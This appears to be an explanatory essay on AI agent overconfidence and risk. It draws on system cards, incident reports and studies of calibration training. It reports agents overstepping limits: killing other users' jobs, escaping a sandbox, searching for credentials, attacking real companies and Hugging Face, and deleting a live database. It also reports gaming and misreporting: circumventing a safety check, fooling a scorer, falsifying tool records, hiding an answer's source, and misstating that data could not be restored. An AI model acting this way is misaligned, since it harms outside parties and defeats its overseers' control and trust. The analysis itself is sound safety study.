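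A simple solution is to add a point for success, making the agent's score *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *c* is its stated probability of success. An agent that forecasts accurately then averages *p*² points, where *p* is its actual probability of success, so it still gains by getting better at the task. Damani and colleagues took this general approach in 2025, according to *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained models to give an answer with a confidence level, and rewarded both correctness and calibration.

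Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is trained for both with a single signal. They used separate signals for reasoning and confidence. On mathematics and programming tasks, they report better calibration than other methods and about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning. If these results hold, a model can become more skilled without becoming more overconfident.

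These methods reward confidence in a single answer. An agent may take dozens of reasonable-looking steps and still fail the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore scored the confidence an agent stated at each step against the final result of the attempt. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In the main experiment, it carried out household tasks in a text-only simulation, with six attempts at each task during training.

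Before training, the agent's average confidence across all steps was 48%, although only about 6% of the steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. After training, its average confidence was between 8% and 16%, depending on the exact reward. An agent could achieve most of this improvement by learning to state a low number every time. The agent improved less at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. On the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The share of tasks completed stayed at about 20%, so the training didn't reduce the agent's skill.

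Hathidara used only early steps for this comparison because late ones can be misleading. If failing attempts tend to take more steps, an agent can appear to foresee failure just by losing confidence with every step. In a separate test on recorded household tasks, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.68, while a formula using only the number of steps taken and the amount of text written reached 0.79.

Most of the improvement came from recognising which tasks were too hard. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of every task. After training, its first forecast helped to separate the tasks it would complete from those it wouldn't. But when the agent succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another, training didn't make it reliably better at telling which attempt was which. In a second simulation, based on text adventure games,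 this ability did improve, but only in the first few steps.

An agent using this method could therefore decline a task it usually fails, but it would get little warning that an attempt at a manageable task was going wrong. Hathidara trained the agent only once with each reward, and a live test on a simulated shopping website was inconclusive. A model twice the size improved slightly. In each case the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, so the results don't show whether the agent would recognise its limits in an unfamiliar setting.

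## Claude Mythos Preview, a more careful model judged to carry more risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes it as the best-aligned model the company had released, on almost every measure. A model is well aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Anthropic also thought that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both judgments can be true because tests that give every model the same tasks can show which one fails least often, but not which will do the most damage once people use it.

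To explain how a more careful model could carry more risk, Anthropic compared it to a mountaineering guide. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous and remote parts of those climbs. The added danger can outweigh her greater caution.

Anthropic gave three reasons why a more capable model might be riskier in the same way. It can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or dangerously misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at breaking into computer systems as Mythos Preview is. It often chooses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, which makes casual supervision less effective. Because it usually works well, people give it more powerful tools, let it do more on its own and watch it less closely.

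### How a lower failure rate can mean more harm

In terms of the formula for expected harm, Anthropic's claim is that a fall in *p*, the chance of failure, mattered less than the rise in *n* and *h*, the amount of use and the harm per failure. Supervision matters too, because people can stop some harmful actions before they do damage. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the rate of harmful actions halves:

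| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful actions attempted | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks |
| Attempts per month | 10 | 10 |
| Share that people stop in time | 80% | 60% |
| Attempts that get through | 2 | 4 |
| Damage from each | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected damage per month | $2,000 | $12,000 |

The newer model attempts harmful actions half as often per unit of work, but its expected damage is six times as high. It does twice as much work, twice as large a share of its harmful attempts succeed, and each success does three times as much damage. Those three changes alone would multiply the expected damage by 12, and the lower rate of attempts halves that to six.

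To keep total damage the same, the newer model would therefore need a failure rate one-twelfth of the older model's, or 1 in 12,000. If the rate only halves, total damage rises if the other changes together multiply it by more than two. In this example, the threefold increase in damage per failure is enough to do that, even if people use the newer model no more than the older one and supervise it just as well.

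In the example, the average damage per task triples, from $0.20 to $0.60, so a user who gives the newer model one task runs more risk than she did with the older one. If people only used the newer model more and nothing else got worse, each task would be half as risky as before. The guide comparison also concerns the risk of each climb, since the seasoned guide leads harder climbs, not just more of them.

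### What the model did

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using Mythos Preview. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. It ended every similar job on the server, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it on a public web page, against the employee's wishes.

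In a third incident, during a test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a closed-off computer environment and find a way to send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version. The company is fairly confident that in all these incidents the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

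The guide comparison only partly fits these incidents. It explains why a mistake by this model could do more damage, but not why the model made the mistake. Ending one job on a server isn't difficult in the way a hard climb is, and ending everyone's jobs after a specific warning looks like plain carelessness.

Anthropic's evidence that the model was nevertheless more careful than its predecessors comes mainly from tests. In one simulation, the model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure with nobody to ask for guidance. The final version took destructive actions 0.3% of the time, significantly less often than any previous model. In another test, Anthropic took real sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, rewound them to just before the destructive action, and had Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose destructive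 actions less often, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original sessions.

Mythos Preview behaved worse than other models in some tests. Outside testers placed models in tasks where an attempt to compromise AI safety research was already under way. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. The testing company Andon Labs had an early version run a simulated vending-machine business against other models, with instructions that only the most profitable would survive. It was substantially more aggressive than the other models, and once threatened to cut off a competitor's supplies to control what the competitor charged.

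The model may also have behaved better in tests than it would in ordinary use. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested.

Anthropic held back the first usable version of the model from wide use by its staff for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of tests. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with that use. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff used the model for real work. Anthropic says this was partly because very long sessions are hard to simulate and partly because the behaviour is rare. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 test sessions.

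Anthropic acknowledges that when it first used the early versions, it didn't know how much risk they posed. So Anthropic misjudged the risk, whether or not the model did. Whether Anthropic was also overconfident depends on how sure it was beforehand that the model was safe.

### Did the model register the danger?

Anthropic calls some of these actions "reckless", but it uses the word loosely for cases where the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits. It generally isn't making a claim about how the model itself assessed the risk. A model that ended all users' jobs would be overconfident if it was too sure the other users would be unaffected, but not if it never considered them or if it recognized the danger and went ahead anyway.

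Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of earlier versions of the model during such episodes. They used a tool that translates this activity into words, and they looked for "features", which are patterns of activity that tend to accompany a particular idea, such as a security risk. Features related to danger or rule-breaking were often active during destructive or forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of either.

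In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change under a digital signature. When the model said it didn't have the credentials to sign, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then went looking for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature related to security risks became active when the search began and grew stronger as the search escalated. When the model's internal activity was translated into text, the text included the words "risky" and "longshot". The researchers found signs that the model represented the search as unsafe or out of bounds, but no clear evidence that it represented the search as wrong. They speculate that its desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk.

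If they are right, the model is more like the pilot who flies low over a holiday resort knowing the danger than the physician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis. The word "longshot" also suggests that the model did not overestimate its chance of success.

In a second episode, an automated safety check stopped the model from giving a program dangerous permissions. The model wrote that the check was right to block it, then immediately planned a way around the block. Features related to evasion and policy violations were active, but the translated activity described the workaround as legitimate. The model seems to have recognized that it was getting around a check but not treated this as wrong. It misjudged what was allowed, which could happen even if it judged its own ability and the danger perfectly.

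A third episode shows why an agent's stated confidence may not be sincere. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search and saw the answer. Nothing in its internal activity suggested that this was deliberate. But it then submitted the answer without disclosing the source, and widened the answer's uncertainty range so that it would not look suspiciously exact. A researcher who trusted that range would have thought the model was less sure than it was.

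When the researchers artificially strengthened patterns of activity associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less before acting and took more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration, paranoia or caution had the opposite effect. Similar differences preceded destructive actions in ordinary sessions, when nobody had altered the model's activity. A relaxed state is not the same as confidence, but these results resemble the finding that confident physicians order fewer tests, since both involve less checking before acting.

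Strengthening the feature for unsafe and risky code had a less predictable effect. In the credentials episode, it made the model more likely to stop and refuse. In some other settings, strengthening such features moderately made the bad behaviour more common, and only a larger increase led to refusals. The researchers think a weak signal may make the model consider the forbidden option, while a strong one also makes it recognise what is wrong with that option.

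These findings suggest that the model noticed the danger, but they don't show that it judged the danger correctly. A feature for security risk may be active because the task involves security, just as a person can read about avalanches without thinking one is likely. Even a model that represents an action as risky could treat a 20% chance of damage as a 1% chance. To test for overconfidence, researchers would need the model's estimate of the probability of damage before each action and a record of how often damage followed.

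### How users come to supervise less

Users' growing trust affects how much damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users have to approve each action by default, but they can let the agent act without asking. Those with fewer than 50 sessions fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

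This doesn't necessarily mean individual users became more trusting. Users who distrusted the agent may have given up before their 750th session, leaving a group that was more trusting from the start. Some users may also have changed the setting because they had learned how the product worked.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving every action to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

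The interruption rate may also overstate how closely experienced users watch. If they let the agent work twice as long in each turn, they have twice as much time to interrupt it, so interruptions per turn could rise even if they paid no more attention. Users most commonly interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction, which often has nothing to do with danger.

Across other products built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and could not see all the safeguards its customers had in place.

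Some of the trust was probably justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But autonomy didn't grow only because the models improved. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without sharp jumps when new models came out. They then got somewhat shorter, and a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

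People are also using agents more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they were in late 2025.

An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even careful users may leave gaps in their supervision. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as deleting a file or reading a password can do harm without leaving any trace in the finished code.

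Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did too, perhaps because heavy users are more likely to hear about them. Wu and colleagues relied on developers' own reports from a non-random sample. They surveyed each developer only once, so they can't tell whether giving an agent more autonomy makes developers review its actions less closely.

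The value of checking a model's work depends on how bad its mistakes are as well as how often it makes them, so a model that makes fewer mistakes doesn't necessarily need less checking. In the invented example, checking a task perfectly would prevent an average of $1 of damage with the older model (1 in 1,000 × $1,000) and $1.50 with the newer one (1 in 2,000 × $3,000). A check on the newer model would prevent 50% more damage on average, even though it would find a problem half as often.

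A user may easily draw the wrong conclusion from her own experience, because she sees problems less often and may never have seen a severe one. If she then supervised the agent less closely, she would offset the gain in safety, which would be a form of risk compensation by the supervisor rather than the agent.

### Who chooses the exposure

One objection is that the guide comparison excuses the developer by making the extra risk sound like a natural result of skill. A human guide can refuse to lead a climb, but Anthropic and its customers decide who may use the model, what tools it gets and how closely people watch it. In the invented example, they could return the damage to its old level by giving the newer model a sixth of the work, about 3,300 tasks a month.

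The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* briefly explains the paradox by saying that more capable models can do more harm if they fail, then quotes the comparison. This explanation omits the part of the risk that comes from people deciding to use the model more freely. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer argues that Anthropic doesn't really clarify the paradox. I think the arithmetic explains how a better-behaved model could be more dangerous, but not why anyone should accept the added danger.

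Anthropic argues that the model's benefits, especially for defending software against attack, justify risks that seem manageable. Largely because of the model's hacking ability, it gave access only to a small number of partners instead of releasing the model generally. It also urged those partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that would be hard to reverse. But Anthropic was judging its own decision, mostly on its own evidence, and a serious incident could also harm people who had no say in the decision.

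### How the risk ratings changed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a formal risk assessment published on the same day as the Mythos Preview card, rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It covers the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that make serious future harm more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and "honest mistakes" by the model, so the rating is of little use for estimating how much damage overconfident agents might do. For example, it would probably not cover an agent that erased the wrong database because it was sure it had the right one.

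Later models did not fit this pattern as clearly. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the model as more capable than Mythos Preview but slightly less well behaved. The new model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its internal activity again indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" but noted that general release had created new ways for harm to arise.

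The pattern also appeared in Claude Sonnet 5, which was less capable than Anthropic's strongest models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, the model posed very low alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about incidents during cybersecurity tests, some of which involved breaches of outside organisations. The new model behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, from July, but better than Mythos 5, which had received the lower risk rating. Anthropic therefore seems to have changed its rating mainly because it was less sure of its earlier assessments, not because the new model did worse in tests.

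This might mean the earlier ratings were overprecise, but well-calibrated forecasters also change their estimates when they learn something new. To tell the difference, we would need to know what probability Anthropic meant by "very low", and how often models with that rating later caused the kind of harm the rating covers.

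## AI agents that harmed real systems during tests and routine work

Anthropic raised its risk rating partly because its models had broken into real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a similar test. A year earlier, a coding agent had deleted a user's live database during ordinary work.

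An agent could do such damage because it misread its setting, for example by taking a real company for a simulated one. It could also know that the company was real but underestimate the danger of its actions. Or it could know that something was off limits and do it anyway. The harm an agent should expect from an action is

expected harm = *r* × *d* × *h*

where *r* is the chance that the target is real, *d* is the chance that the action damages a real target, and *h* is the amount of harm if it does. An agent that misreads its setting puts *r* too low, and one that underestimates the danger puts *d* or *h* too low. An agent that disregards a limit may have all three right, in which case it isn't overconfident. An agent can also be wrong about *r* without being overconfident, if it had good reason to think the target was simulated.

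These models write out their reasoning before they act. Most of the evidence about what they believed comes from that text.

### Three real organisations in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

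The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic also hadn't told the models where they could and couldn't look for the text.

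In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web address. When it had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It collected login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

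During an exercise involving a fictional company, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It expected the fictional company to install the package. Instead, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model obtained the security company's login details and used them to get further into that company's systems.

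Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. Both reasons were poor, since the authorities were genuine and a real computer would also have given the year as 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

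Publishing the package also took a lot of effort. To open an account, the model needed an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that let it sign up. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that the package was going to the real PyPI.

The third model, which Anthropic was using only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets online when it couldn't reach its fictional one. It broke into one company's application, assuming that the machines were simulated and its actions therefore harmless. When it later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

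According to their written reasoning, all three models thought for most of each run that their targets were simulated, though all three noticed signs that the targets were real. The research model stopped once it thought its target was real, so it probably wouldn't have attacked if it had thought so from the start. Opus 4.7 also concluded that the company was real but continued, so it didn't need to believe the company was simulated to attack it. It may still have thought the attack was allowed, which is the reason Anthropic gives, but Anthropic reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

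The research model was the newest of the three and behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

The models had good reason to start by assuming that everything was simulated, since such exercises often include realistic details and very few runs ended in a break-in at a real organisation. But a model that is usually right can still fail to notice what has changed, like a skier on a familiar slope. Even a small doubt should matter when the possible harm is large. Suppose Mythos 5 was 99% sure that PyPI was simulated, and its package would do $100,000 of damage if PyPI was real. The expected harm would still be $1,000, which is a lot to accept for success in an exercise.

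### A second look at Mythos 5

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations.

By September, Anthropic had become more critical of Mythos 5. In a new assessment, the company acknowledges that the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Anthropic now considers this incident the most worrying of the group and describes the model's behaviour as misalignment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* concludes that the assessment contradicts the July explanation.

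The model's actions alone don't show whether it sincerely thought PyPI was part of the exercise. A model that did would also have tried to open an account, since the exercise might have required one. How it handled the evidence is more revealing, because it accepted weak reasons for the conclusion that let it continue and never reconsidered that conclusion. This could be overprecision, or the model could have been looking for an excuse. Even a person in that position might not know which it was, because people who want to do something often sincerely come to believe what suits them.

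Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it happened in January but that the company did not find it until August. Anthropic's record therefore looked cleaner than it was for about seven months. The victims couldn't be relied on to correct that record, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had noticed the break-ins.

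### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a target program through one specified flaw. Under their instructions, agents that used any other approach would fail. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the attack that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another after they found a way to communicate. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

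At first, it was unclear whether the agents had understood what they were doing. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they might not have considered it cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had access to much more of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

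In a sample of the transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorised access only to the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Hugging Face employee may still have been right that the agents weren't trying to break anything, because they were mainly looking for information.

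Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. It was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

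OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they did not have time to check the classification closely. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and they could have had either motive without misjudging the danger to Hugging Face.

However, the agents were wrong about the scorer. They had understandably inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that it would read transcripts. OpenAI's scorer did not, so they could have submitted their answers and received perfect scores. Their mistake was about how OpenAI would mark their work, not about whether Hugging Face was real. Correcting it would have removed the main reason for the attack without making the agents any more careful.

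### What the agents were careful about

The agents could be cautious when their own results were at stake. One considered tampering with the scoring process, estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, and dropped the idea. After another agent disappeared during a risky experiment on its own machine, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

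The agents also made some overconfident predictions. When their machines began to reset unexpectedly, one agent claimed to have found a regular pattern and told others to prepare for the next wave. Wijk and colleagues found that it had very little basis for this claim. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly said so. This looks like overprecision about an event that the agents could check within hours.

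Fewer agents let concern for Hugging Face limit what they did. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because this would be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). Most of the agents that raised ethical concerns continued with the attack. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

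OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent was the main driver of the attack. During training, agents had sometimes earned rewards for going out of bounds. One agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. An agent could learn from this that crossing a limit is rewarded, without forming any false belief about the danger.

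OpenAI's staff had also received warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the service, and responders discovered that someone had taken control of it. They blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had set up a new message board by the next day.

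Those earlier events could have caused harm outside OpenAI but did not. The company repaired the service, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. According to his public posts, it nevertheless ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent later told him that it had panicked after its database queries returned nothing.

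If that explanation is right, the agent may have inferred that the database was already empty or broken and that there was little left to lose. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

The second mistake could have been overprecision, since the agent presented a false claim about its own tools as fact. It was not overconfidence about safety, because the claim exaggerated the harm. If Lemkin had believed the claim, he might have lost the data for good.

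He had given the agent a clear warning, and it admitted afterwards that it had disobeyed him. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating live databases from development copies so that an agent without access to the live data couldn't delete it, whatever it believed. Claude Mythos Preview similarly ended other users' jobs on a server despite specific warnings to be careful.

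### Which explanation fits which incident

| Agent | What it took the setting to be | What people had told it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research model | A simulation, until it saw evidence otherwise | That it was in a simulation | Misread setting |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, according to its reasoning | That it was in a simulation | Misread setting or disregarded limit |
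| Claude Opus 4.7 | A simulation, then a real company | That it was in a simulation | Misread setting, then probably a disregarded limit |
| OpenAI's agents | A test that they could pass by fooling the scorer | To use only the specified flaw | Disregarded limit |
| Replit's agent | Possibly an empty or broken database | To change nothing without permission | Disregarded limit, possibly with an underestimated danger |

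The label is least certain for Opus 4.7 because Anthropic had set no explicit limit on where it could look. The model disregarded a limit only if it understood that its permission to attack a simulated company did not cover a real one. In the two runs where it concluded that the real company was part of the exercise, it may have misread its permission instead.

None of these incidents is a clear case of an agent that knew its target was real, thought it had permission and underestimated the danger. Such mistakes may still be common, because the best-documented incidents aren't a fair sample. Companies have more reason to investigate a break-in at another organisation than a botched update to a customer's files. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents and wants AI companies to log them systematically. A complete log would give a better idea of how often each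 explanation applies.

The explanations also suggest different remedies. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were out of bounds. OpenAI's agents already had a clear instruction to use only the specified flaw, but that wasn't enough.

Stronger instructions and controls might still have helped. OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. This suggests that how often a model crosses a limit depends heavily on how people set it up, even if its skill stays the same.

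### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

An agent's written reasoning is most credible when it admits something the agent had no obvious reason to invent. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. The agents falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but they did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning.

Agents may not stay this candid in their reasoning. One wondered whether its thoughts were logged, and an agent that expects people to read its reasoning may be more careful about what it writes.

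An agent's stated belief is weaker evidence of what it actually believes when the belief makes a forbidden action seem acceptable. Saying it was in a simulation gave Mythos 5 a justification whether or not it believed this. noze also describes a case in which the model's reasoning persuaded a monitor. If an overseer relies on an agent's explanation, a false belief or an excuse can mislead both the agent and the overseer.

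What an agent leaves out of its written reasoning is even weaker evidence. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but they warn that their searches could have missed clear examples. In Claude Mythos Preview, internal activity related to danger sometimes appeared with no clear sign of it in the written reasoning, so an agent that never mentions a risk may still have registered it.

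An explanation that an agent gives after the event is a separate case. Replit's agent did not mention panicking until Lemkin asked what had happened. Its answer may have been a plausible story that fit the damage rather than an account of what led it to run the command.

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. That model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Such a bias would tend to make the agents look more innocent, so it can't easily explain the finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds, but it could have skewed the breakdown of their motives.

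Changing the evidence and rerunning the model is a better way to test its stated belief. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought PyPI was simulated, it should stop when the transcript is edited to make clear that PyPI is real. Anthropic made such edits as part of the assessment in which it described the model's behaviour as misalignment. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

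## Which human mechanisms could operate in an AI agent

We can't assume that the mechanisms behind human accidents also operate in AI agents, because each mechanism needs certain conditions that an agent may not meet. A trader who becomes reckless after a run of good trades has to remember the trades, and a skier who stops fearing a slope must once have feared it. An agent may have no memory of its last task and nothing like fear. An experimenter can test for most of these conditions by changing one thing about the agent's situation and running it again.

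| Mechanism | What it needs | Does an agent have it? | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone who gives a more skilled agent more or harder work | Yes | Total harm rises while failures on any given task become rarer |
| Familiarity | Experience of similar settings where nothing went wrong | Yes, from training | Fewer checks in a setting that looks like training than in an equally dangerous one that doesn't |
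| Self-attribution | A record of results that gives successes extra weight | Depends on the record | Confidence rises more after a success than it falls after an equally surprising failure |
| Misread near misses | A record that treats a lucky escape as a success | Often, if training rewards only the final result | Risky steps become more common after lucky escapes |
| Risk compensation | Awareness of a protection, and something to gain by using it up | Probably | More destructive commands when the agent knows it has a backup |
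| Loss of fear | A response to danger that weakens with repetition | Unclear | The response fades over many safe outcomes while the danger stays the same |
| Wish for status | A motive to impress others | Possibly, by imitation | More risk-taking in front of an audience |

The middle columns are mostly argument, and the last column describes tests rather than results. The closest measurement for risk compensation comes from *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which reports that tools that return unreliable material, such as web search, systematically made agents overconfident. But being too sure of an answer is different from taking more risk. An agent that deletes files more freely because it has a backup may also be acting sensibly, unless the backup covers less than the agent assumes.

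### Memory and training as records of success

Self-attribution bias could operate in language models, which explain people's results in a similar way. In *Talent or Luck?* (2025), models tended to credit people's success to effort or ability and blame their failure on circumstances, although the pattern varied between models. They may have learned this from human writing. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) proposes testing whether a model explains its own results this way by telling it that it has succeeded or failed at a task and asking how far internal factors explain its performance. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) uses the term for a related tendency to rate an action more favourably when it appears to be the model's own, which it found across ten models.

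Biased explanations of individual results can grow into overconfidence only if the agent retains those results. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes early agents that carried nothing over from one task to the next. Past successes can't make such an agent bolder, because it starts every task in the same state.

An AI agent can still learn within a session, but some models hardly do. When GPT-4.1 played a gambling game in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between the round number and the risk it took was only 0.03 for one of the characters it played. GPT-4.1 also learned little from its results in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, unlike Claude Sonnet 3.5.

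A slot machine would make a good test of self-attribution bias, because winning on one takes no skill. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average. A model with the bias would raise its bets more after wins than it lowered them after losses.

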